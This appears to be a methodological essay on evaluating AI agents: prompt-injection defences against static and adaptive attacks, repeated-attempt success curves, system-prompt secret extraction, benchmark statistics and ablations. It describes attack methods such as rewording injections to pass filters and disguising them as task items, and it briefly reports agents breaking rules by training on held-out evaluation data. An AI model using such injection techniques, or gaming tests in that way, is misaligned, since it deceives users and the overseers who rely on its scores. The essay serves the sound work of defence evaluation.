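The choice of attack affects the measured benefit of a safeguard. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, DataFilter cut the static attack's success rate from 50.4% to 14.4%, a reduction of 36 points. It cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 34.7% to 26.5%, a reduction of 8 points. If each system is scored on the attack that succeeds more often against it, the reduction is about 24 points, from 50.4% to 26.5%. The adaptive results alone understate DataFilter's benefit because the adaptive attack was weaker than the static one against the baseline.

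### How large is the gap?

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared static and adaptive attacks against seven safeguards on two small models. On average, the strongest adaptive attack's success rate was higher than the strongest static attack's by 20.1 points on Qwen3-4B and 11.5 points on Llama 3.1 8B, or 15.8 points across both models.

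The static attacks ran on 420 cases. The adaptive attacks were expensive, so they ran on only 40, chosen because the undefended agent was already vulnerable in those cases. This selection may explain some of the gap. Taking the strongest of six attacks on so few cases also tends to overstate attack success, just as picking the best of many scaffolds overstates an agent's performance.

Comparing each safeguard with the undefended agent on the same cases avoids much of this problem. On Qwen3-4B, static attacks succeeded on average 33.3% of the time with no safeguard and 3.3% with PIGuard. Adaptive attacks succeeded on average 32.1% of the time with no safeguard and 33.8% with PIGuard, so PIGuard's 30-point advantage disappeared.

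RETA, the safeguard developed by He and colleagues, did hold up. It trains the model to check whether each action follows from the user's request, using varied attacks generated during training. Adaptive attacks succeeded in 2.9% of attempts (7 of 240) against RETA, compared with 12.5% against MetaSecAlign. But under those attacks, MetaSecAlign completed 69.2% of the users' tasks, while RETA completed 55.8%. RETA's developers ran this test themselves, and someone else might find attacks that they missed.

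### Running an equal attack

An evaluator can apply the same procedure to the new system and every baseline:

1. State what the attacker knows and controls. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect the model's internals, those who can see its numerical scores and those who see only its output. An evaluation should also say which material the attacker can edit and whether they know how the safeguard works.
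2. Fix an attack budget for each arm. It should cover the number of attempts per scenario, the computing cost and the hours that people spend studying the system. If money is short, a random sample of scenarios is better than a selection based on how one arm performed.
3. Tune the attack separately to each arm, including the baseline. Reusing attacks developed against one system gives the other an advantage.
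4. Allow repeated attempts, and report success after several different numbers of them.
5. Check successes by hand, along with a sample of failures.
6. Report utility with and without attacks beside the attack success rate.

Even a careful study can tune its attacks unequally. Progent and DRIFT both use a second language model to help decide which actions to allow. To save money, *AutoDojo* developed its attacks with one model in that role and measured the results with another, GPT-4o. It describes the resulting success rates as lower bounds.

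Manual checks are necessary because automated attacks can exploit the scoring instead of the agent. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker learned a trick that earned high scores, but those scores didn't measure the safeguard's strength. The contest's automatic grader also made mistakes, so human judges ruled on disputed entries.

Every arm must use the same definition of a successful attack. The contest's rules required an attack to achieve the attacker's goal and let the agent finish the user's task. The automated attacks only had to achieve the attacker's goal, so the researchers applied that looser standard to both in the main results.

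The share of submissions that succeed is a poor measure when the attackers are people, because their skill and effort vary so much. In the contest, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash agent and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard running. The difference is more likely due to who attacked each version, or how practiced they were, than to PromptGuard making the agent easier to fool. A more informative measure is whether anyone succeeds within a fixed number of attempts.

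### Success over repeated attempts

A safeguard that usually stops one attack may not stop the tenth. The security company Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with strong prompt injections, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The last column shows what would have happened if every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance:

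| Attempts | Measured success | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The expected figures use the same calculation as an agent's retries: 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* for *k* attempts with a chance *p* each. The measured curve probably rises more slowly because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If scenario *i* has its own chance *p*ᵢ, the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds at least once is

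1 − average of (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*

This figure is never higher than it would be if every scenario had the average chance of a successful attack, because attacks on easy scenarios succeed early and further attempts on the hard ones add few successes.

Evaluators therefore can't predict the rest of the curve from a single-attempt score, and the ranking of two systems can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Suppose each attack on system A has a 4% chance of success in every scenario, while attacks on system B always succeed in a tenth of scenarios and never in the others. After one attempt per scenario, A looks safer, with an attack success rate of 4% compared with 10% for B. After 100 attempts, attackers have succeeded in 98% of scenarios against A but still only 10% against B.

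Attack success also depends on the setting. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, a reduction of 21.5 percentage points.

More recent attack success rates are much lower. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, citing the system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the model. In a broader Gray Swan test, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Those two models can be compared with each other, but these figures can't be added to the Opus 4.5 curve because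 the tests and numbers of attempts differ.

Buyers often can't make such comparisons between companies. According to VentureBeat, in spring 2026 Anthropic published results for several different numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score based on known attacks, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

A short test can also miss a later failure. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from a chatbot's instructions, making ten attacks per round. After 25 rounds, five safeguards that relied largely on a language model had leaked only partially. By round 277, all five had leaked their secrets, and the leakage had usually jumped suddenly after a long period with almost none.

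A program that blocked any reply containing text from the instructions allowed no leaks in 500 rounds. However, the grader counted a leak only if a reply contained a secret or a passage of the instructions word for word, which is almost exactly what the program blocked. If the chatbot had revealed a secret in altered form, both the program and the grader could have missed it.

### When the attack fails

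A low attack success rate may mean that the safeguard is strong or that the attacker is weak. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, ran into this problem with their own safeguard, which trains a model to act as it would without the injection. In static tests on the model Gemma, RAISED cut attack success from 39.5% to 1.0%. They then tried PISmith, which trains an attacking model by rewarding successful injections.

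For most combinations of model and safeguard, PISmith never earned any reward. Without an occasional success, its training couldn't favor better attacks over worse ones, so it couldn't improve. Dhouib and colleagues left these runs out of their results rather than report a 0% adaptive attack success rate, writing that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". They claimed only that RAISED resists static attacks.

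The choice of attack method can change the measured success rate several-fold. In *AutoDojo*, the best of four earlier adaptive attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time against DataFilter, while *AutoDojo*'s own attack succeeded 33.4% of the time with the same number of tries against the agent. An evaluator who had used only the earlier methods could have concluded that DataFilter was robust. Two of the earlier methods normally train for much longer and did better with their usual budgets, which is another reason to state the budget.

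Evaluators can catch some weak attacks by running them on the undefended agent first. A fixed template succeeded against undefended Gemma 39.5% of the time, so an adaptive method that never succeeded against the same model would clearly be broken. An attack can pass this check and still be too weak to test a safeguard. It's safer to use several methods, include human attackers and report the best result for each arm.

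### Is a determined attacker realistic?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a safeguard can be broken at all, not how much work it takes. A fair objection is that few real attackers have such resources. *AutoDojo* adds that attacks developed with help from human experts are hard to reproduce, and that real attackers usually can't see a safeguard's internal scores.

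The objection has less force when successful attacks need little effort. In the table for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search needed between 13 and 46 tries. *AutoDojo* needed even fewer against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, where success was 26.0% after two rounds and rose only to 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Success fell to 23.4% when the researchers let the attacker see PIGuard's scores and why each attempt had failed, because the attacker concentrated on passing the filter and wrote injections that the agent ignored.

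When an evaluation states the attacker's budget, readers who expect different kinds of attackers can all use it. No experiment can establish that an agent is "robust to prompt injection", because that claim covers every possible attacker. An operator can, however, compare their own situation with a result such as "Attackers who saw only the agent's output succeeded in 34% of scenarios within ten attempts". If the operator reliably blocks an attacker after ten failures, the ten-attempt figure may be the right one. But if the agent reads public web pages, one planted injection might reach thousands of users' agents, and each gives the attacker another attempt.

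### Filters that judge text and rules that block actions

A filter checks whether text looks like an injection, so attackers can try to express the same goal in text that looks harmless, as they did against the Sanitizer. A rule that blocks payments to unknown accounts works however the injection is worded. To get past it, an attacker has to find a harmful action the rule allows, change a value the rule relies on, or mislead whatever writes the rules.

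*AutoDojo* mostly tests the first approach. It rewrites injections but keeps the attacker's goals fixed, so it can't switch to a goal that the rules permit. Progent's attack success rate barely changed, which is good evidence that rewording doesn't help much against it, but weaker evidence that it would withstand an attack aimed at its rules. A later section covers an adaptive test of Progent.

Attack success also depends on the user's request. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request spelled out the whole task, but 54.2% of the time when it left the choice of action to outside material. For example, if a user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, an injection can look like another item on the list. With Progent, attacks on these open-ended requests succeeded only 8.3% of the time, partly because its rules often limited the agent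 to reading.

An evaluator comparing a filter with a set of rules should give attackers the same budget against each and let them use it differently against each one. The test also needs enough tasks in which the agent's next step depends on what it reads, because on other tasks a design that fixes the steps in advance avoids most attacks. In *AutoDojo*'s AgentDojo tests, the choice of action depended on outside material in only 4 of the 57 user tasks.

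## Deciding how many runs a difference needs

Suppose a new agent solves 33% of a benchmark's tasks and the baseline solves 31%. An agent's score changes from run to run, so the baseline may come out ahead if someone repeats the test, even with identical budgets, prompts, sandboxes and attacks. Evaluators therefore need enough data to tell a real difference from luck.

### Why identical runs give different scores

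Two identical runs can differ even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. The order can depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice.

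*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two attempts by the model Qwen3-32B at the same task in Django, a web framework. Both ran at temperature 0, and their outputs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one attempt planned to "search for" a piece of code, while the other planned to "check" the source code. The "search for" attempt looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other looked through the whole directory and solved the task.

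The researchers collected 60,000 such attempts on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical run falls from the average, was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. For some combinations, it exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0.

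Setting the temperature to 0 never reduced the standard deviation, but it changed how well some agents performed. With one scaffold, the average score of the model DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because this can bias the average or make results depend more on which tasks the benchmark contains.

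Whether an agent solves a task often depends on chance. With the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run. In five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time.

### 31% against 33%

On 500 tasks, 31% is 155 solved and 33% is 165. Suppose each system ran once on its own random sample of 500 tasks. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

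√(0.31 × 0.69/500 + 0.33 × 0.67/500) ≈ 0.029

or about 3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −4 to +8 points. Even if the new system really is 2 points better, it would score lower than the baseline in about a quarter of such tests.

Power is the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size. With the usual 5% limit on false alarms, 80% power for a 2-point difference requires

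(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.31 × 0.69 + 0.33 × 0.67)/0.02² ≈ 8,500

independent task runs per system, each on a different task. With 500, the power is only about 10%. Large differences are much easier to detect. For 31% against 41%, about 360 tasks per system are enough.

### Pairing the systems on the same tasks

Evaluators can do better by running both systems on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. Some tasks are hard for both systems, and pairing removes the part of the variation that they share:

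Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

Suppose the 500 tasks turned out like this:

| | Baseline solves it | Baseline fails |
|---|---|---|
| New system solves it | 105 | 60 |
| New system fails | 50 | 285 |

The new system's lead comes entirely from the 110 tasks where the two systems' results differ. The standard error is √(110 − 10²/500)/500, or about 2.1 points, and the interval runs from about −2 to +6 points. For 80% power, the evaluator now needs about 4,300 tasks, roughly half as many as before.

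These counts are invented, but they fit a pattern that *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found on SWE-bench Verified and many other benchmarks. The standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of one system's score. Pairing requires no extra runs, but it does require both systems' results on every task, which is another reason to rerun a baseline instead of copying its overall score from a paper.

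The interval may still be too narrow if the tasks come in related groups. Miller found that allowing for the groups tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test with several questions per passage. SWE-bench takes its problems from only 12 projects, so a system that handles one project badly may fail many tasks for the same reason.

### Why repeats can't replace new tasks

Few benchmarks have 4,300 tasks, so evaluators often run the same tasks several times. This reduces the effect of chance in each attempt, but not the effect of which tasks the benchmark happens to contain. *New Report*, published in 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A difference between two models can be significant on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider population.

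Miller's formula for the number of tasks includes both kinds of luck:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*ω*² + *σ*²/*K* + *σ*²/*K*)/*δ*²

Here *δ* is the difference to detect and *K* is the number of attempts per task. *σ*² is the variance between repeated attempts at the same task, and it appears twice because there are two systems (assumed to be equally variable). *ω*² is the variance in one system's advantage over the other from task to task. More attempts per task shrink the *σ*² terms but leave *ω*² unchanged.

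Suppose that in the paired example, each system's overall score has a standard deviation of 1 point between runs:

| Attempts per task | Standard error with 500 tasks | Tasks needed to detect 2 points | Task runs per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 points | 4,300 | 4,300 |
| 10 | 1.6 points | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Unlimited | 1.5 points | 2,300 | – |

No number of repeats on 500 tasks would be enough here. New tasks also require far fewer runs, although someone has to write them.

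Repeating each task is more useful when the two systems are very similar. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang compared two models trained from the same starting point and found that the standard error from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of that from random variation between attempts. A small change to one scaffold may produce a similar pattern, but two unrelated agents are likely to have different strengths, so the choice of tasks will probably matter more.

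Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that nine runs per agent can detect a 2-point difference when the standard deviation is 1.5 points. With 500 tasks, that is 4,500 task runs per agent, far fewer than 8,500. But their calculation applies only to which agent is better on those 500 tasks.

### Repeating a single job

A company may care about only one task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave agents working code that predicts which flights will leave late and asked them to improve it. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The score was the chance that the resulting program ranks a late flight above an on-time one.

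With rule-breaking runs excluded, the typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, while the averages of all six pairings spanned only 0.0095. When the researchers compared three runs of one agent with three of another using the same model, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that detecting differences like those they observed between agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs per agent.

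Keeping the best program from three runs still raised the median score by 0.0081. However, the seven highest scores all came from runs that had broken the rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation. A company can therefore run an agent three times, reject any program that breaks the rules and use the best of the rest, but this won't show which agent is better.

### How selection creates gains

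Reporting the best attempt's score as an improvement is misleading because, as in the scaffold searches described earlier, that score is partly luck. A single run of the baseline hasn't been picked for its high score. If developers try ten versions that are all as good as the baseline, and scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, they will typically report a gain of about 2.3 points that doesn't exist.

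*Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in programs that automatically rewrite an agent's written instructions. These optimizers keep a rewrite if it scores higher on a small set of development tasks, at most 30 in this study. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the reported gains from two of the optimizers, SkillOpt and GEPA, were 3 to 17 points. On fresh tasks, the 16 sets of instructions that the study's three optimizers produced with its two models scored an average of 0.1 points higher than the original instructions.

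To see how much of the gains selection alone could explain, the researchers simulated the same process with rewrites that changed nothing. In 56% to 94% of these simulations, the gains matched or exceeded those that SkillOpt and GEPA had reported with DeepSeek. Both optimizers also measured their gains from the lowest of the original instructions' two or three development scores, which made the baseline unusually weak.

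Some improvements did hold up. With GPT-6-Luna on a benchmark of business workflows, all three optimizers gained 4 to 6 points on fresh tasks.

Readers can't allow for selection if developers don't disclose how many versions they tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before launching Llama 4. Their effect on the best score depends on how similar the variants are, since near-copies tend to answer the same questions correctly by chance. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate that 27 related variants could inflate the best score by the same amount as 5 to 19 independent ones would.

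Of 394 claims that a model on another leaderboard was better than the one ranked just below it, 391 rested on a lead too small to rule out chance, even if the developer had tried only one version.

### Selecting on development tasks and reporting on fresh ones

Developers can try any number of versions if they choose one using development tasks and then test it on tasks they didn't use to make the choice. The new score may still be too high or too low by chance, but selection no longer biases it upwards.

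Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, enforce this separation when testing how well AI models improve scaffolds. On one benchmark of questions about business documents, they split the tasks into three groups:

- The model can see full records of the agent's attempts on 49 development tasks, which help it find out what goes wrong.
- It sees only an overall score on 98 validation tasks, which it can use to choose between versions.
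- It never sees the 99 test tasks. A server runs them after the model has submitted its final version.

The researchers run the original scaffold and the final version three times each on the test tasks, so the baseline gets as many runs as the new system. The test tasks stay separate from the development tasks only until someone uses the test results to change the agent, for example by adjusting it after a disappointing score and testing it again.

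Repeated testing can also improve the selection of rewrites. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, a rule that accepted any rewrite with a higher score accepted 24% to 41% of the rewrites that changed nothing. Requiring a rewrite to score higher a second time reduced this to between 6% and 17%. The stricter rule still accepted 55% to 94% of the rewrites that really solved two more development tasks.

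### When one benchmark is not enough

More tasks from the same benchmark may not settle a claim about agents' work in general. The October 2026 reliability study by Hardy and colleagues, introduced at the start, estimated how much variation came from models, tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks. It defines the reliability of a ranking as

reliability = lasting differences/(lasting differences + variation that could change the ranking)

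with both quantities measured as variances. When the aim is to rank the underlying models across varied kinds of work, the projected reliability is about 0.44 with one benchmark and 0.75 with nine, for the same total number of tasks. At 0.44, the unwanted variation is larger than the lasting differences between models. At 0.75, it is a third as large.

Adding tasks to a single benchmark helps much less. Even an unlimited number would raise the reliability of its model ranking by at most about 0.10, because the ranking would still depend on which scaffolds the evaluators used. Spreading tasks across benchmarks can also save money. The full set of evaluations cost more than $47,000, but Hardy and colleagues project that running about 14 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks would cost about $8,100 and reach a reliability of 0.71.

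These projections assume that future benchmarks and scaffolds resemble those in the study. The data contained too few repeated runs to measure run-to-run variation separately. A buyer choosing between two complete systems for one kind of work has less need for nine benchmarks, because single benchmarks ranked complete systems reliably.

### What to report

Many benchmarks still publish one run per agent with no confidence interval, according to *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025). Anyone who claims an improvement should report four things:

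- the number of runs per task for each system, including the baseline
- the paired difference and its 95% interval, and whether the interval covers only these tasks or similar new ones as well
- the smallest difference that would change a decision, chosen before the test
- the results for every version tried, including the ones the developers rejected

The smallest difference that matters determines how large the test has to be. In the paired example, one run on 500 tasks has 80% power to detect a difference of about 6 points. If an operator would switch systems for a 4-point gain, the test is too small, and its interval of −2 to +6 leaves the decision open. If the operator would switch only for a gain of at least 10 points, the same interval is enough to decide against switching.

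## Finding which component causes the gain

When a new system beats a strong baseline, its developers usually want to know which component caused the gain. The standard method is an ablation, which removes, adds or replaces one component and measures how the score changes. The result also matters to buyers, because a component that adds nothing still uses tokens and needs maintenance.

### What an ablation can show about cause

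If two versions of a system differ in only one component, and there are enough runs to rule out luck, that component caused the difference in their scores. Comparing a system before and after a redesign is much weaker evidence. *Co-Sight Harness* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the telecoms company ZTE that turns requirements into designs in more than 200 steps. After a redesign, the share of jobs it finished unattended rose from 50% to 100%. But the redesign changed the agent's coordination, retrieval and evaluation together, so the researchers ran separate ablations to measure what each contributed.

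An ablation's result applies only to the system, model and tasks tested, and it doesn't explain why a component helps. *Verifiable Memory* (2026) trains an agent to manage its memory using two kinds of feedback, one on individual memory operations and one on the whole attempt. When each kind was used alone, feedback on operations helped more on two benchmarks, and feedback on whole attempts helped more on a third. *Verifiable Memory* notes that these results fit the intended roles of the two kinds of feedback but don't prove that they play those roles.

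Removing a component can also break whatever depends on it. *GNNVerifier* (2026) introduces a program that checks an agent's plans. In several settings, the agent did worse with one stripped-down version of this checker than with no checker. The drop after removing a component can therefore be larger than the gain from adding it to a simple agent.

### Two parts that only work together

Suppose developers add two parts to a coding agent, one that writes tests and one that runs them. Tests are useless if nothing runs them, and so is a test runner with no tests. The agent solves 50% of its tasks with neither part, 50% with either one alone and 60% with both. The main ablation designs would give these results:

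| Design | Versions needed for *k* parts | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one part at a time | *k* + 1 | 10 points for each part |
| Add one part at a time | *k* + 1 | 0 points for the part added first, 10 for the other |
| Test all combinations | 2^*k* | 0 points for each part alone, 10 for having both |
| Test a planned fraction of the combinations | Often half of 2^*k* | Not useful with only two parts |

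Removal credits the two parts with 20 points in total, although the agent gained only 10. Adding them in order gives all the credit to whichever part came second. Only the full set of combinations reveals the interaction, which is the gain from having both parts beyond what they add separately:

interaction = both − writer only − runner only + neither = 60 − 50 − 50 + 50 = 10

Removing one part at a time can also understate what each part contributes. If either part alone raised the score from 50% to 60% and having both added nothing more, removing one would leave the score at 60%. A developer might conclude that both were useless, delete them and lose 10 points.

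*RPMS* (2026) tests an agent on simulated household tasks with all four combinations of two parts, a set of rules and a memory of past experience. The full system succeeded on 59.7% of tasks, 23.9 points more than a standard agent, and the rules alone added 14.9 points. The memory-only version is needed to tell whether the other 9 points come from the memory itself or from combining it with the rules.

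Testing every combination of parts makes good use of runs, because each run provides information about every part. Interactions, meaning how much one part's effect changes when another is present, are harder to measure. With two parts and equal numbers of runs per combination, the interaction's standard error is twice that of a part's average effect, so measuring the interaction as precisely takes four times as many runs.

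### All 32 combinations of five components

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested every combination of five common components: tools, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection (having the model evaluate its own work). These are some of the results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 100 maths word problems:

| Components | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tools | 22% |
| Tools, reflection | 33% |
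| Tools, reflection, reasoning | 43% |
| Tools, reflection, reasoning, memory | 42% |
| All five | 24% |

Reflection and reasoning nearly doubled the score, and planning then undid almost all of that gain. Comparing only the full system with tools alone would therefore suggest that the other four components add almost nothing. With 100 problems, each score has a margin of error of up to 10 points.

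The Shapley value is one way to divide the credit. It averages what a component adds over every possible order of adding the components. On these problems it was +0.194 for tools, +0.065 for reflection and −0.057 for planning. Shapley values always add up to the total gain, but they can hide interactions. For example, the test writer and test runner would get 5 points each, although neither is useful alone.

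A component's effect can also depend on the model. On questions that require combining several facts, adding reflection to an agent with tools lowered the 8B model's score from 0.233 to 0.193 across ten repetitions. It raised the 70B model's score from 0.369 to 0.441, but only in a single run. With Claude Haiku 4.5, all the tested combinations scored about the same.

The best combination's first score was partly luck, as in the scaffold searches described earlier. In its first run on these questions, the 8B model scored highest with tools alone, at 0.284, but that setup averaged only 0.233 over ten runs. It still beat the full system, which averaged 0.177.

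### Testing half the combinations

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, made four additions to Claude Code to help it write input files for scientific simulators:

- a search tool for the simulator's documentation
- a memory sheet of common terms and patterns
- a validator that the agent can run on its files
- a final check that stops the agent from finishing with missing or invalid files

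The researchers tested eight of the 16 possible combinations, those with an even number of additions: none, each of the six pairs, and all four. Each addition was present in four versions and absent from four. This selection also prevented an interaction between two additions from distorting the average effect of any single one.

On 17 tasks for GEOS, a simulator of underground processes, versions with the search tool scored 0.880 on average and those without it scored 0.917, where 1 is a perfect match to the reference files. The search tool seemed to lower the score by 0.037. The other three additions each raised or lowered it by 0.011 or less.

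Testing only half the combinations makes some interactions impossible to tell apart. Versions with both or neither of the search tool and the final check averaged 0.010 lower than versions with exactly one of them. But those versions also had both or neither of the validator and the memory sheet, so either pair could have caused the difference, which is also small enough that it could be chance.

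The most useful addition depended on the simulator. On OpenFOAM, which models fluids, the final check raised the score by 0.168 and the other additions made almost no difference. On LAMMPS, which models molecules, the memory sheet had the largest effect with a DeepSeek model, raising the score by 2.13 points out of 10, but it added only 0.09 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These results come from single runs.

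### Adding and removing parts of one workflow

Wang and colleagues ran an additive and a subtractive ablation of the ZTE agent, each with 120 cases and 13 repetitions. In the additive study, "gates" means checks that each step must pass, plus saved progress that lets the agent redo failed steps. Content quality combines how much of the required content the agent included with how much of its output was correct.

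| Version | Jobs completed | Content quality | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 50% | 0.267 | 440 min |
| With gates | 75% | 0.334 | 250 min |
| With better retrieval | 60% | 0.519 | 400 min |
| With both | 90% | 0.569 | 170 min |
| Longer prompt and more retries, same computing budget as both | 60% | 0.336 | 415 min |

Gates mainly helped the agent finish jobs, while retrieval mainly improved the content. Gates alone raised completion by 25 points, and retrieval alone raised it by 10. Together they raised it by 40, so the interaction added 5 points to the sum of their separate gains.

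The subtractive study started from a full system that completed 88.3% of jobs. Removing the checks lowered that rate by 22.5 points, removing saved progress lowered it by 17.5, and removing either independent evaluation or retrieval lowered it by about 4. These losses add up to 48 points, but the full system was only 38 points better than the original agent, so some of the gain was counted more than once, as with the test writer and runner.

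Removing independent evaluation slightly raised the quality score. The researchers attribute this to the agent grading its own work too generously. An ablation can therefore distort the measurement if the removed component helps with grading.

The numbers need independent confirmation, because separate measurements would rarely agree so closely. The two studies used different cases, yet the original agent had exactly the same completion rate, quality score and time in both. The full systems also had identical quality scores.

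### Replacing a part instead of removing it

Removing a component usually also reduces model calls, tokens and running time, so a lower score may be due to the missing component or to the reduced computation. A replacement control keeps the computation by putting something else in the component's place.

Suppose an agent reviews its work in one extra call that uses 2,000 tokens. To test whether the content of the review matters, an evaluator could replace it with an equally long review of an unrelated task. The placebo debate described earlier was this kind of control. To test whether reviewing is a good use of the budget, the evaluator could instead spend the same tokens on another attempt at the task. A review could pass one test and fail the other.

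The last row of the ZTE table is a control of the second kind. On the same computing budget, a longer prompt and more retries raised completion by 10 points, while gates and retrieval raised it by 40. Extra computation therefore explains at most a quarter of the 40-point gain, unless using it differently would have raised completion further.

Text meant as a neutral substitute can still affect the score, because irrelevant text can confuse a model. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) uses several substitutes to study how earlier tasks in a session affect an agent. It keeps the earlier requests but replaces the agent's responses with unrelated text, a stock phrase such as "Sure, I can help", or nothing. It also tests keeping the responses and replacing the requests. If unrelated text gives a lower score than no text, the unrelated text is probably harming performance. Evaluators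 should therefore test both removing a component and replacing it.

### When the differences could be chance

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, developed a method called RCTA that reads the record of a failed agent run to find the step where the decisive error began. It found the exact step in 24.1% of 1,140 failures, compared with 13.2% for the best of five other methods. The comparison did not match the methods' token budgets.

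To see which parts of RCTA mattered, the researchers removed or replaced four of them, one at a time, on 200 failures. They replaced the part that selects relevant excerpts from the record with one that supplied the same number of evenly spaced excerpts.

| Version | Exact step found | *p*-value after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 28.0% | – |
| Evenly spaced excerpts | 22.0% | 0.17 |
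| Without instructions passed between agents | 24.5% | 0.75 |
| Without backward reasoning | 25.0% | 0.75 |
| Without output validation | 26.5% | 0.75 |

All four changes lowered the score, but none did so significantly after correction for multiple tests. The correction is necessary because each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so four independent tests have a 19% chance of producing at least one. The researchers used Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. The *p*-value for the excerpts was about 0.04 before correction, so their effect would have appeared significant without it.

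The parts could still be useful despite these results, because the test had 80% power only for differences of about 9 or 10 points. Three runs of the full method on the same 30 failures scored 26.7%, 30.0% and 43.3%.

The instructions passed between agents may matter a lot in some cases. Among 41 failures where the decisive error was in such an instruction, removing the instructions lowered accuracy by 26.8 points. Among 39 other failures with recorded instructions, removing them made no difference. This fits the researchers' explanation, but they call this subgroup analysis exploratory. RCTA's lead over the other methods is much better established than the contribution of any one part.

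### The Little Scientist

In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built an agent that follows the scientific method. Before each change to a program, the agent writes a hypothesis and predicts the score. It then makes the change, tests it and explains any difference between the prediction and the result. When it gets stuck, a second agent suggests a new way of looking at the problem.

Smith, an independent researcher, asked the agent to find short DNA patterns where proteins bind. The agent wrote an algorithm called DALE, which scored 0.842 across 132 datasets, compared with 0.803 for the standard tool STREME. The score is the chance that a method ranks a real binding sequence above a decoy. DALE's lead was unchanged when Smith excluded the 15 datasets used for feedback during development. DALE was also 11 times as fast as STREME.

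To test whether the scientific method caused this success, Smith preregistered an ablation, writing down the comparisons and stopping rules before collecting data. The study eventually had ten versions of the agent, all using the model GLM-4.7. Each version ran ten times, with 15 tested programs per run.

The baseline was one-shot sampling, in which a fresh agent writes one program without seeing earlier attempts. Smith collected 114 samples with the full scaffold's prompt and 88 with a plainer one. The expected best score from 15 samples was about 0.846 for both prompts.

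| Version | Average score after 15 programs | Compared with plain-prompt sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 0.890 | Better |
| Full scaffold without explanations of wrong predictions | 0.854 | Better |
| No scaffold, but with stored records | 0.850 | Better |
| Full scaffold without notes on causes | 0.849 | No clear difference |
| No scaffold | 0.846 | No clear difference |
| Full scaffold without predictions | 0.843 | No clear difference |
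| Full scaffold with only an overall score as feedback | 0.832 | Worse |
| No scaffold, with only an overall score as feedback | 0.811 | Worse |
| Full scaffold with an enforced worksheet | 0.807 | Worse |
| Full scaffold | 0.794 | Worse |

Seven of the ten versions failed to beat sampling. The full scaffold had the lowest score and used 111 million tokens per run, 7 to 8 times as many as 15 one-shot samples. The minimal prompt contained only the problem, the test interface, a starting program and the last attempt. It used about 7 million tokens per run and was the only version that clearly beat sampling with both prompts.

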